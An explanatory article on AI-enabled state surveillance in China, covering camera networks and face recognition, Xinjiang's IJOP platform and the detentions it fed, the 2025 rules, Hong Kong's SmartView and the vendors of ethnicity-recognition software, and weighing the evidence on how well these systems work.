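# AI-enabled state surveillance in China: camera networks, Xinjiang's police platform and the dispute over how well they work

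## How the nationwide camera networks are built and run

Police across China use networked cameras in public places, face recognition software and linked databases to identify people and track where they go. Local governments have built most of these networks since 2003 under a series of overlapping national programmes, and no single agency or computer controls them all.

China's camera networks were added to a much older system of records. *Designing Alternatives to China's Repressive Surveillance State* (Peterson, 2020) says that the surveillance state began in the 1950s. ChinaFile, an online magazine of the Asia Society, recounts in its 2020 report on surveillance purchases that in the early decades a person's work unit kept a file on them, and few people could change jobs or towns. Today each citizen has an 18-digit national identity number for life. People give it to board a long-distance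 train, check into a hotel or register a phone, so police who have the number can link the resulting records.

Around 2000 the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry, began moving its files into shared databases under a project called Golden Shield, better known abroad for its part in internet censorship. An article in the magazine OneZero, carried on the website of the Georgetown University research centre CSET, dates the project to 2003 and reports that the ministry's databases came to include 96% of citizens. One database held household registration, past travel and criminal history. Local police also kept blacklists, and would send officers if someone on a list tried to book a bus, train or plane ticket. All of this worked without cameras, but cameras with face recognition let police find a passer-by's identity number when the person hasn't shown a card.

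The Ministry of Public Security leads most of the national programmes, but local bodies do the buying. Local public security bureaus report to the ministry through several layers, and Communist Party committees supervise them at each level. In ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*, a count of contract awards, about 65% of purchasers had "public security" in their names. Most of the rest were general local governments, Party law-and-order committees and the unarmed "urban management" forces that police street vendors.

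The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim, Turkic people of about 12 million, nearly all of whom live in Xinjiang, in China's far west. The government has detained very large numbers of them since 2017, and Xinjiang's police run the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which selects people for investigation. ChinaFile found that Xinjiang shares many of its surveillance schemes with the rest of the country. The main difference it found was that Xinjiang's authorities watch all members of particular ethnic and religious groups.

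### Skynet and Sharp Eyes

The ministry's first nationwide camera campaign, Safe Cities, started in 2003, and Skynet grew out of it in 2005. Skynet's planners promised round-the-clock coverage of major districts, streets, schools and business centres, and part-time coverage of minor streets. Skynet was an urban programme, and coverage was extended to the countryside later, through a county experiment.

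In 2013 the government of Pingyi, a county in Shandong province with about a million people and some 300 police officers, began installing cameras in urban and rural areas. By 2016 it had more than 28,500, including at least six in even the smallest villages. The OneZero article, which takes these details from state media, also reports that residents installed a box that let them watch live footage on their televisions and press a button to summon police. They could watch on smartphones too. Residents often reported mundane problems, such as a collapsed manhole cover or a suspected multilevel marketing scheme in a nearby building, which police reportedly broke up with warnings and fines.

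In 2015, nine Party and state bodies extended the idea nationwide under the name Sharp Eyes, a reference to Mao Zedong's remark that the people have sharp eyes. They intended it to cover rural areas and connect rural systems to urban ones. Their stated aim was to have cameras covering all key public areas by 2020. According to SHINE's *China to install video cameras in key public areas*, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced that cameras would fully cover places such as roads and that the authorities would share the information the cameras gathered.

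It is hard to establish whether the programme met its 2020 coverage goal, partly because each locality could define "coverage" as it liked, which left outsiders no common standard to check against. ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software* gives the example of Shishan, a town in Guangdong province, where officials defined 30% coverage as 30 cameras per square kilometre. That came to about 9,900 cameras for the town, and full coverage would have taken more than 33,000. Chicago, a heavily surveilled American city, had about 50 government cameras per square kilometre in 2018, so it would be half covered by Shishan's definition. OneZero found that public reports did not show whether China had met the 2020 goal, though they suggested that it had come very close.

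Several levels of government, and sometimes residents, pay for the camera networks. Central funds pay for much of the work, according to OneZero, and cities and counties pay for their own networks. Contracts from 2018 put the city of Zhoukou's surveillance spending level with its education spending. Residents of Linyi, in Shandong, raised 13 million yuan (about $2 million) towards full camera coverage. Town governments also buy networks. In 2025 Anting, on the edge of Shanghai, sought a contractor to supply and maintain a complete town-level network, according to the Jiading district procurement centre's *安亭镇公共安全视频监控图像联网应用服务项目*.

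### From a face on camera to an officer

ChinaFile studied in detail the surveillance plans of Xiqiao, a Guangdong town of roughly 300,000 people. The plans include three cameras at the bus station. Suppose a woman steps off a bus there. Vendors' products differ, but nearly all modern face recognition follows the same steps.

Whether a camera captures a usable picture depends heavily on where it is mounted. Xiqiao's planners ranked places by how easily a camera could see faces there. "Core" points were places such as security checkpoints, where people queue and pass one at a time. "Key" points, such as hospital and mall entrances, had wider, less orderly flows of people. Pavements and scenic areas ranked lowest.

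In the detection stage, software searches each video frame for faces, cuts them out, finds landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and rotates and scales each crop to a standard pose. The software does not identify anyone at this stage.

A neural network turns the cropped face image into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred. Engineers train the network on many photographs of many people until it produces similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. No single number represents a feature such as the nose or chin, and only the distance between lists is meaningful.

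The computer compares the new list, *a*, with a stored list, *b*, by measuring how close they are. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

The operator sets a match threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. In a hypothetical example with a threshold of 0.60, a woman who scores 0.71 against one stored photograph and below 0.40 against all the others produces one match. A lower threshold identifies more of the people the police want, including those in bad light or half turned away, but also produces more false matches.

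**Alert and response.** If the matching photograph belongs to a watchlist, the system sends an officer the captured image, the stored photograph, the place and the time. The stored photograph is linked to a name and often an identity number, which the officer can use to open other records. Someone then has to decide whether the two pictures show the same person and whether to send anybody.

The comparison step takes two forms, which are often confused under the name "face recognition". In face verification, the computer compares a face with one stored photograph, as at a station gate where the traveller has presented an identity card. In face identification, it compares a face with many stored faces to find out who the person is. The woman in Xiqiao presented no card, so the cameras there must do identification. Identification is harder because each additional stored face adds another chance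 of a false match.

Police can use images of a face even when it matches nobody on record. Some procurement notices asked for software in which an officer picks several pictures of the same person from a "snapshot library" and the system maps that person's route. This requires storage, and the police keep the extracted data longer than the video. In a 2019 tender from the Shantou government, also in Guangdong, a district wanted 21 face recognition cameras that would send their feeds to a district centre for storage and analysis. Images would be kept for 30 days and data for 90.

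### ChinaFile's study of 76,000 notices

Most detailed knowledge of these networks comes from government procurement notices. Chinese government bodies must publish their tenders, and ChinaFile's researchers, unable to report on the ground, collected 76,375 notices that officials had posted on a central website between June 2004 and May 2020. They included notices that contained a surveillance keyword, such as "facial recognition camera" or "Sharp Eyes", and whose purchaser's name contained a keyword for police, Party security committees or similar bodies. About 7,000 of the notices came with supplementary documents, some hundreds of pages long, in which officials explained what they wanted and why. The researchers used a narrower set of 22,061 contract awards to study spending and buyers.

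ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* reports that the number of procurement notices rose by nearly 1,900% between 2010 and 2019, and that authorities in at least 998 counties, a third of China's total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019 alone. Awards that mentioned Sharp Eyes totaled more than 14 billion renminbi ($2.1 billion) between 2016 and 2020. The phrase "human face" appeared in one award notice in 2009, about 350 in 2018 and 470 in 2019.

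These figures are imprecise, as ChinaFile explains in its account of the method. Some provinces post notices diligently and others do not, so part of the growth could reflect more posting. Officials also remove notices. Only 176 of the 76,375 notices came from Xinjiang, during the years of its heaviest build-up, and the researchers think officials there probably deleted some after news coverage. One purchase can also produce several notices, which can inflate the count. On balance, the researchers regard their totals as undercounts, which seems right because the dataset relies on officials to publish notices and keep them online.

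The specifications show that some purchases were far more ambitious than others. The typical camera was a networked high-definition model of two to four megapixels. Any camera with a sharp enough picture can feed face recognition software, but dedicated face cameras remained a minority. Xiqiao sought 300 of them in addition to more than 1,100 other cameras. Chongxin county in Gansu province asked for nearly 400 cameras in 2019 and listed five as compatible with face recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple that draws tourists.

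Some tenders asked for ambitious features, though a tender is no evidence that any of them worked. Police in Luchuan county, Guangxi, wanted an algorithm that could detect wigs and false moustaches. Two counties in Gansu described, in identical words, a system that would give everyone it recorded a daily risk score, with points for things like entering an area for the first time. Dozens of notices asked for automatic detection of cars new to a district.

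ChinaFile judged coordination of the cameras "partial at best, its efficacy uncertain", and rejected the idea that the system can track anyone anywhere. It found no single database that holds all the country's surveillance data, and many procurement notices in which officials sought to buy ways to connect systems that did not exchange data. It also concluded that China already has the most invasive and omnipresent surveillance capabilities in the world. The notices are much stronger evidence for the finding about coordination than for this global ranking, which would need comparable data on capability from other countries.

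The networks remained fragmented after 2020, when the dataset ends. In a 2026 tender, Shanghai's Changning district police wrote that their existing video platform could not take in cameras from outside the police and shared poorly with other government networks. They wanted a channel to the district's own Sharp Eyes platform, eleven years after the launch of the programme meant to connect such systems. The central government is also still working on how to connect them. The Standardization Administration of China's *Technical requirements for video and image information sharing and exchanging network* (2025), a recommended national standard for exchanging public-security video, took effect in May 2026.

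### How many cameras there are

Published totals run from 20 million to 700 million. Most of the disagreement disappears once each figure goes back to where it came from.

| Figure | What it describes | Origin | Private cameras? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | Skynet, in 16 provinces and cities | Chinese state media, from 2017; repeated by ChinaFile | Apparently not |
| 176 million | All of China, 2016 | Estimate by the market-research firm IHS Markit | Yes |
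| Over 200 million | All of China; in press use since 2018 | OneZero, on CSET's site | Yes |
| 626 million | All of China, forecast for 2020 | IHS Markit | Yes |
| 700 million | All of China, recent | Rankings such as those of the website Comparitech | Yes, to judge by its size |

The figure of 626 million cameras is a forecast rather than a count. IHS Markit added its estimate of 176 million existing cameras to the about 450 million more it expected buyers to install by 2020. The firm later lowered its forecast to 567 million by 2021. That is in line with the estimate in The New York Times' *China's expanding surveillance state* (2022) that more than half of the world's nearly one billion surveillance cameras were in China. Many of these cameras belong to shops, offices and apartment blocks, and the police do not necessarily have a link to them.

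Local figures allow a rough estimate of the number of government-run cameras. Scaled to a country of 1.4 billion, Pingyi's 28,500 cameras for a million people would imply about 40 million, and Xiqiao's 1,400 for 300,000 people would imply about 6.5 million. Both places were ahead of their neighbours, but the figures are years old, and full coverage as Shishan defined it would raise the total. Even so, government-run cameras plausibly number in the tens of millions. The figure of 700 million, or one camera for every two residents, is an upper bound on what the police might someday connect and cannot be the size of a police network.

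### The national rules of 2025

Two sets of national rules now govern this equipment. The first, the State Council's *公共安全视频图像信息系统管理条例* (2025), is a decree on public-security video systems that took effect on 1 April 2025. It requires local governments to install and pay for cameras on main roads, bridges and squares, while operators of malls, schools, hospitals, stations and similar places install their own at key locations that government departments help to choose. Nobody may put cameras in hotel rooms, dormitory rooms, toilets or changing rooms. Operators must post signs and, within 30 days of switching on a system, tell the county police its location and the number and type of its cameras. In principle, the police should now be able to count a large share of China's public cameras.

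Operators must keep footage for at least 30 days, then delete any that has served its purpose. State bodies may view and retrieve it for law enforcement, emergencies and other statutory duties. They must follow legal procedures and go no further than the duty requires, but the decree does not require them to get court approval first. If officers abuse the system, their superiors discipline them, and criminal law applies in serious cases. Private violators face fines of up to 20,000 yuan (about $2,760), according to a Law Library of Congress summary reproduced in *China; Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information* (lcbackerblog, 2025).

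The Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued the second set, the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which followed on 1 June. Its definitions make the same distinction between one-to-one verification and one-to-many identification. On paper the protections are substantial. Anyone who processes facial data must tell people so, assess the privacy risk beforehand, keep the data on the device unless the person consents to its transfer, and offer another way to prove identity.

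The face recognition rules do not exempt the police by name, but they contain exceptions that police can use. The duty to inform people does not apply where another law or administrative regulation lifts it, and the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lifts it for state bodies when notice would hinder their work. The ban on sending face data over the internet has the same exception, and the State Council's decree, which covers systems that transmit images, presumably qualifies. The rules also allow face recognition equipment in public spaces where public security requires it, which is the reason police give for having it. A separate clause exempts research and the training of algorithms entirely. In practice, the rules restrain gyms, shops and landlords far more than public security bureaus.

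### Hong Kong's street cameras

The Measures apply only in mainland China. Hong Kong has its own privacy law, and its police turned on face recognition on 16 November 2026 for SmartView, a street camera programme they began in 2024. Reports of the network's size differ. *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026), a news-agency report in Noovo Info, put it at over 5,000 cameras. The police gave a figure of more than 10,000 in a statement reported by Zhao (2026) in *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, for the state-run Global Times. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the "SmartView" programme* (2026), the government's own paper, explains the gap, as police had installed about 5,000 cameras and connected about 6,000 belonging to other departments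 and organisations. The plan is for 60,000 by 2028, with shopping malls joining the network. In The Standard's *Facial recognition could come to HK's CCTV network*, the police commissioner, Joe Chow, agreed when asked that the goal was coverage as dense as that of mainland cities.

Hong Kong's police have been unusually open about how they plan to use facial recognition. Officers can enter a suspect's face and search recorded footage from chosen cameras and times. They can also enter the face of, for example, a missing person with dementia, and the system alerts them when that face appears on a live camera. According to press accounts of a 5 November briefing, collected in *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), an officer of at least inspector rank must approve each use, and the police run matching only on particular cameras because they lack the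 computing power to cover them all. According to the police statement, officers review whatever the system flags before acting on it. The force keeps footage for up to 31 days and face recognition data for up to 180.

The police credit SmartView with helping to solve 2,192 cases and make 2,831 arrests by the end of October 2026. Nearly all of that came from ordinary footage and number-plate reading, since face matching was not yet in regular use. The only public evidence for face matching so far is one case from an October trial, in which officers entered a photograph of a missing care-home resident in their eighties and found the person within an hour and a half of the report.

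## How Xinjiang's police platform selects people for investigation

Xinjiang's police platform, the IJOP, flags residents for officials to check on, including people the police may not have been looking for. This differs from camera networks, which help police identify people and trace their movements. Xinjiang's authorities began using the IJOP in late 2016 and early 2017, as they began detaining Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims on a huge scale.

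After deadly riots in 2009 in Urumqi, the regional capital, officials set out to merge records from banks, railways, phone companies and other sources into one database, according to engineers who spoke to the Associated Press for Kang (2025), *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*. After bombings in 2014, the government launched a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism. In March 2016 China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, announced that it had won a contract to build a program that would collate data on people's everyday behaviour and predict terrorism. Chen Quanguo, who became Xinjiang's Party secretary that year, told officials to "round up everyone who should be rounded up". The resulting camps held up to a million people, according to credible estimates. The government calls them vocational education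 and training centres.

### From a record to a detention

Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a May 2019 study of the IJOP's mobile app. The platform gets some of its data automatically from cameras, checkpoints, electricity records, petrol stations and wifi sniffers, which log the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. At some checkpoints, gates known as "data doors" also read identifiers from people's phones without their knowledge. Officials collect the rest by hand. Since 2014 the government has sent some 200,000 cadres to visit households regularly, and the app has fields for a resident's height, blood type, political affiliation and other details. The platform files all of this data under the person's national identity number.

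Police also search phones directly. According to The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021), an investigation of a leaked Urumqi police database, officers plugged people's phones into a scanner nicknamed the "anti-terrorism sword" and added the contents to the IJOP. In one week of April 2018, police in a neighbourhood of about 30,000 people searched the phones of 2,057 people this way and ran face recognition on 935, and reported no suspects.

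Suppose a woman in Kashgar fills up her brother's car. Since July 2016, petrol stations in Xinjiang have read number plates at the entrance and required drivers to swipe an identity card. The IJOP compares the two records under a rule that amounts to this:

*If the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, then send an official to investigate.*

Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the system appeared to run on conditional statements like these, and that it might be less sophisticated than the authorities had advertised. Other rules flagged people who used more electricity than normal, whose phones had gone "off-grid", or who had stayed abroad "too long". Some flagged people for things their relatives did, such as opening a new phone account. These rules don't require artificial intelligence. Once someone has decided that driving another person's car is worth investigating,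 a database query can find everyone who has done it. It is unclear whether the central system also uses more complex algorithms.

The platform sends the flag to an official's phone as an "investigative mission", with the person's details and the reason for the flag. The official visits or questions the person, or people close to them, and fills in a form. For unusual electricity use, the options include new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation". The official then reports whether the person seems suspicious and whether the police should investigate further.

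According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), a later analysis of a leaked list of detainees, police and other administrative officials decide whom to detain, apparently without prosecutors or courts, although China's constitution requires one or the other to approve an arrest. Police act faster at checkpoints, where the app's code contains three responses to a person who matches an alert: collect information, hold for interrogation, or arrest immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved about freely for a week after his release from a detention centre, until an alarm went off as he entered a mall. Officers told him that they updated the list every day and that he should stay out of public places.

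A case may continue even after police report that they do not suspect the person. Urumqi police received an IJOP order to investigate a group on the messaging app WeChat that had advertised free travel. They picked up one man, a Uyghur who had never heard of the group, and wrote that they had no suspicion of him. They still confiscated his phone and arranged for a cadre to watch his household, apparently because of his eldest sister's religious activities.

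### Taking the app apart

Human Rights Watch obtained a version of the app dated 20 November 2017 in early 2018. It hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer the app, working back from the finished program to its code and design. The team recreated dozens of the app's screens, and a person who knew the app recognised them.

The code contained a list of 36 "person types" that officials should pay special attention to, and another of 51 network tools that they should treat as suspicious. Most of the tools were foreign messaging apps, such as WhatsApp, Viber and Telegram, but the list also included virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around internet censorship. According to Human Rights Watch, Chinese law does not make it a crime for individuals to use any of them. One woman living abroad said officials had found WhatsApp on her husband's phone during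 a visit to Xinjiang. He told them that it came with the phone, and she sent a receipt to prove it, but the authorities took him to a camp shortly afterwards.

Human Rights Watch found that many, perhaps most, of the behaviours the platform singles out have no clear relationship to terrorism or extremism. Some entries concern violence, such as those covering families of people who had blown themselves up.

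The researchers had no username or password, so they never logged in, and they did not connect to the IJOP's servers. They could see what officials might be ordered to investigate, but not how often each rule produced an alert or how the central system ranked people. For some pages, they had only the code. The study is therefore good evidence of what the app's designers considered suspicious in late 2017, but much weaker evidence of what happened to people flagged for investigation.

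The first edition of Human Rights Watch's report stated that the app used Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii, to compare faces with identity photographs. After Megvii objected, Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Face++ code belonged to the log-in function and did not work, and it corrected the report. The app did have a face verification function, but copies of the original text wrongly attribute it to Megvii.

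### One week in June 2017

Figures on what happened to people after the platform flagged them come from the China Cables, a set of classified documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in November 2019. They include four bulletins about the IJOP and a telegram on how to run the camps. Experts who reviewed the documents said they were confident that they were genuine. The Chinese embassy in London called them "pure fabrication and fake news".

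The most useful source is the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), number 14, which covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June. That week the platform reported 24,412 "suspicious persons" to local governments. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to "education and training", detained 706 (3%) under criminal law and put 2,096 (9%) under preventive surveillance. The English translation describes another 5,508 (23%) as "temporarily unable to be detained". The bulletin gives no outcome for the remaining 419.

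| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to "education and training" | Criminally detained | Share detained either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | None listed | 68% |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | 92% |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 32% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 58% |
| Total as stated | 24,412 | 15,683 | 706 | 67% |

The numbers of people flagged in each prefecture add up to 200 more than the stated total, so at least one number in the translation is wrong. That error is too small to explain why officials in Hotan detained nearly everyone on their list while those in Kizilsu detained a third. The people flagged in the two prefectures may have differed, but whether they were detained seems to have depended a good deal on local officials.

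The phrase "temporarily unable to be detained" implies that officials would have detained these people if they could. They included people who had moved away, dead people whose documents others were using, and students and public officials described in the bulletin as "difficult to handle". Excluding these 5,508 people raises the share detained from 67% to 87%.

The high detention rate doesn't show that the platform was good at finding dangerous people, because it only measures how officials responded to the flags, and their superiors had told them how to respond. The same bulletin described the people and clues identified by the platform as a major hidden risk to stability, and called for harsher measures where someone had several tags. If the platform had picked 24,412 names at random and officials had detained two-thirds of them, the total would be the same. Testing the predictions would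 require an outcome that did not depend on the flag, such as how many flagged people later committed violence compared with similar people the platform had not flagged. Mass detention makes that comparison almost impossible, because people in camps have little chance to commit the violence the system supposedly predicted.

The signals the platform used could be weak. According to another bulletin, reported in The Irish Times' *China Cables*, an IJOP analysis found that 1,869,100 Uyghurs, about one in six, had used Zapya, an app for sharing files between nearby phones, over roughly a year. The authorities counted 32 of these users as having "joined terrorist organisations", or about one in 58,000.

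### The reasons officials wrote down

The Aksu List, a leaked spreadsheet that Human Rights Watch analysed in 2020, nonetheless includes using Zapya among the grounds for detention. It names more than 2,000 people from one part of Aksu prefecture whom officials detained between mid-2016 and late 2018, and gives the batch in which the IJOP selected each person and the reason it selected them. To check whether the list was genuine, Human Rights Watch showed it to Uyghurs abroad, who identified 18 of the people named as close relatives.

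Most flags concerned people's relationships, their communications, or travel or stays with someone the authorities already suspected. Other recorded reasons included studying the Quran without permission, having too many children, repeatedly switching off a phone, and being "born after the 1980s". Some reasons went back decades, and officials detained one man partly for studying the Quran in the mid-1980s. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the people on the list but accused no one in that group of committing or plotting violence. About four in five of that group were listed because of something a relative had allegedly done.

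The entry for a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T lists her offence as "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the entry recorded their length to the second. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister, who had heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was now working in a factory and could go home only at weekends.

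The list covers one area and includes only people officials had already detained, so it can't show what share of flagged people officials let go. It is strong evidence of why officials detained people, because they wrote the entries for their own use.

An official who had worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch how those numbers came about. The official said that officials at first arrested people who spread terrorist videos or funded militants, but after arrest quotas were introduced, they began taking people more or less at random and accusing them of extremism. Those taken included drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and people the officials considered lazy. Six other former officers and administrators described quotas to Kang.

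The quality of the checks also fell because officials had too many missions to do properly. When the platform lost track of a villager, officials would visit and suggest an explanation, such as that the villager had been working in the fields for the last few days. If the villager agreed, they entered that in the app and left. By mid-2019, one official said, "nobody is doing this work properly". As a result, some of the information fed back into the platform had little basis in fact.

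Officials also used the IJOP in deciding whom to release. Under the China Cables telegram, staff had to check it for new problems with a detainee or the family before letting anyone go. The leaked Karakax List, from a county in Hotan prefecture, covers 311 people who had been in camps and whose relatives had gone abroad and not returned. *The Karakax List* (Zenz 2020) points out that the relatives were not the main reason for most of the detentions. Officials wrote up each person's family, social circle and religious upbringing and then recommended release or further detention. They eventually recommended release for about three-quarters of the 311, which often meant supervised factory work.

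### Risk scores and Landasoft's software

Kang's 2025 investigation also describes a scoring scheme and a second supplier. Administrators in Xinjiang rated residents as high, medium or low risk, often on a 100-point scale with deductions for things like growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. A 30-year-old Uyghur could lose points for age and ethnicity alone, regardless of behavior. In Kang's account, administrators questioned people, computed the scores and then decided whom to detain. This process sounds more like scoring a questionnaire than using a predictive model.

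The supplier was Landasoft, a Chinese company that had once resold IBM's i2 police data analysis program and later copied it. *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role in China's digital police* (Kang, 2025) describes the evidence: more than 20,000 leaked Landasoft emails and a large database, which reporters checked against phone numbers and public records. Kang writes that Landasoft's software "powered" the IJOP. Human Rights Watch, however, had found procurement notices that named a CETC subsidiary as the IJOP's supplier, and another company then owned by CETC developed the app. The Urumqi database obtained by The Intercept came from a Landasoft reporting tool, and documents in it refer to the IJOP as a government system that sends orders to local police.

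These accounts are compatible. Most likely CETC built the platform and the app, while Landasoft supplied software for analysing the data and handling alerts. Landasoft's software drew on a central police database to compile a dossier on each person and attach tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". It is unclear from the published evidence whether that software ran inside the IJOP or alongside it.

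The platform made mistakes. Leaked emails show Landasoft engineers rushing to fix a bug so that police could release hundreds of people categorised as high-risk. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, recalled that officers heard that "computers cannot lie" and often obeyed the software out of fear. When the IJOP flagged Parida Qabylqai, a hospital pharmacist who had visited her parents in Kazakhstan, her boss assumed it was an error. Then he looked her up, found her name and told her she would end up in the camps.

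Fear and exhaustion can both weaken a check meant to catch errors, because officials may be too frightened to overrule a flag or too tired to look into it. This account can therefore be consistent with that of the official who waved villagers through with a leading question, though the two seem to conflict.

### The government's defence and the UN assessment

The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance technology to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity", respects privacy and does not target any ethnic group. It added that Western countries use such technology too. Officials described the camps as schools that steered people away from extremism, and said all the trainees had graduated by December 2019. The government also credits its approach with the absence of terrorist attacks in Xinjiang since 2016. Even if that record is accurate, the IJOP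 operated alongside mass detention and a dense network of police posts, so no one can tell from the record what the platform contributed.

The claim about ethnicity is partly right about how the IJOP was designed, but it doesn't match how the system was used. Human Rights Watch found that the IJOP collects data on everyone in Xinjiang and that most of the app's criteria mention neither ethnicity nor religion. However, Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the Aksu List is Uyghur, although a fifth of the local population is not. The Urumqi database had a search marker that grouped Uyghurs with terrorists and ex-convicts, but no marker for Han Chinese, the country's majority.

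The UN human rights office reported its conclusions in August 2022, after reviewing laws and official documents and interviewing people, including 26 former detainees. It found the official methods for identifying extremists simplistic and saw no evidence that the listed signs, such as beards or giving up alcohol, were connected with violence. It also concluded that the camps had held people against their will, and it described patterns of torture or other ill-treatment there. Some former detainees recalled being told only that they were on a list, or that there was a quota to fill.

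### Use since 2020

Officials also used the platform for purposes that did not depend on the camps. Human Rights Watch found that by 2018 and 2019 they were using IJOP data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief. In Turpan, they used it to select politically reliable people for a programme that sent Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China. The authorities have since scaled back the visible signs of policing in Xinjiang, according to The China Project's *How China controls Xinjiang*, but that reveals little about what happens to the data.

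The system may also have spread beyond Xinjiang. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC built an IJOP in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, for 281 million yuan (nearly $43 million). Ningxia has China's highest concentration of Hui, a non-Turkic Muslim minority. Human Rights Watch called the evidence preliminary and could not establish how police there used the system.

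*Hardwired Repression* (Kondi 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, still refers to the IJOP in the present tense, but its new material is about data centres and other systems. One of these systems is at a vocational school run by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that governs parts of the region. The school's October 2024 contract specified 15 face recognition terminals at building entrances and the cafeteria, and software that sends staff an alert with a photograph when a student breaks curfew.

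## Software that labels faces as Uyghur, and the sanctions on its makers

Chinese identity records list each citizen's ethnic group, so police can look up whether someone they have identified is Uyghur. Software that guesses ethnicity from a camera image is useful mainly for people they have not identified. Police have ordered it for places far from Xinjiang. The US government has restricted exports to several of the companies that make it.

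### How a classifier labels a face

Developers start with photographs that people have labelled by ethnic group. Minzu University of China, a Beijing university for ethnic minorities, built one such collection, partly to study the "cross-race effect", people's tendency to recognise faces of their own race more easily. *A Spiking Neural Network Based Cortex-Like Mechanism* describes the collection, which has 112,000 images of 1,120 people from the country's 56 official ethnic groups.

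They then train a neural network as they would for face recognition, but this network scores ethnic groups, and training continues until the correct group usually gets the highest score. Suppose a system with three groups gives a new face scores of 2.0 for Uyghur, 0.5 for Han and 0 for everyone else. A common way to turn these scores into shares is to take the exponential of each (7.39, 1.65 and 1) and divide by the total, which makes the Uyghur share about 74%.

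That figure depends on the mix of faces in the training photographs, so it is not the chance that the person is Uyghur. In a city with very few Uyghurs, most people who get such a score could be Han.

The system can store the label as a tag, so that an officer can later search for every face tagged "Uyghur" that passed a certain camera in a given week. It can also send an alarm when the Uyghur score passes a set level. Unlike face identification, these uses don't need a stored photograph of the person and don't produce a name. A classifier can only choose among the groups its developers gave it, so a system with only the labels "Uyghur" and "Han" will assign one of them to a Kazakh passer-by.

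### A study of students in Dalian

In *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried to find which parts of the face distinguish Uyghurs, Tibetans and ethnic Koreans. They recruited hundreds of students from these groups at Dalian Minzu University in north-east China. Their software located landmarks on each face and measured the distances between them, and an algorithm selected the distances that best separated the groups. The researchers used these to define three T-shaped regions of the face, which they called "quite effective" for recognising ethnicity, though their abstract gives no accuracy rate. The same regions were unsuitable for recognising individuals in a standard set of faces.

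Researchers have published accuracy rates for similar work. *DeepEthnic* (2019) lists a 2017 classifier that sorted faces into Han, Uyghur and non-Chinese with an average success rate of 99%, though the non-Chinese faces may have been easier to classify. *Do They All Look the Same?* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports only 75% accuracy in sorting Chinese, Japanese and Korean faces, compared with 39% for human judges and 33% for guessing. These rates depend on the test photographs, so they don't carry over to street cameras.

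Some criticism of the Dalian study concerned consent. Curtin University in Australia, where one co-author worked, concluded that he should have sought its ethics approval, and it asked the publisher, Wiley, to retract the article, Needham reported for Reuters. A journal notice with the same title as the study, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), says the researchers had ethics and consent approval from elsewhere. The journal's own doubts were about the photographs. The researchers said they collected them in 2014, but images apparently from the same set appear in a 2010 paper, according to *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024). It is hard to check what the students agreed to if nobody can establish when the pictures were taken.

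Better paperwork would not satisfy people who object to the purpose of the research. The paper, whose authors had Chinese government funding, recommended face recognition for border control, customs and public security. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told the surveillance-industry publication IPVM that software for detecting Uyghurs is "not permissible" under international human rights standards because it targets one group for persecution. Ethnic labels have defensible uses, such as checking whether face recognition works equally well across ethnic groups, but it is much harder to think of a defensible use for an alarm that goes off only for Uyghurs.

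### Hikvision's camera and the Hainan contract

Most of the public evidence on who sells this software comes from IPVM, which searches company websites and procurement notices. Its findings range from advertisements, which show only that a company offered the software, to actual orders.

Hikvision, a state-controlled company, is one of China's largest camera makers. In May 2018 IPVM reported that Hikvision had shown software at a Chinese conference that marked people as "ethnic minority" or not. The following year IPVM found that Hikvision's Chinese website advertised a camera as able to recognise a person's sex, skin colour and ethnicity ("such as Uyghurs, Han"), as well as glasses, masks, caps and beards, with at least 90% accuracy. The page had been up for about seven months. Hikvision deleted it when IPVM asked about it in November 2019, and declined to comment.

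This advertising leaves little doubt that Hikvision offered the function for sale, but its single accuracy figure for attributes ranging from caps to ethnicity is not a test result.

Hikvision later told the Danish newspaper Politiken that the function "was not focused on any single ethnic group" and had been removed through a firmware update. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* points out that the company offered no proof, and that the statement fits the 2018 minority software better than it fits a camera whose listing named Uyghurs. Hikvision also had a reason to keep the function, because the Ministry of Public Security's guidelines for face recognition included it.

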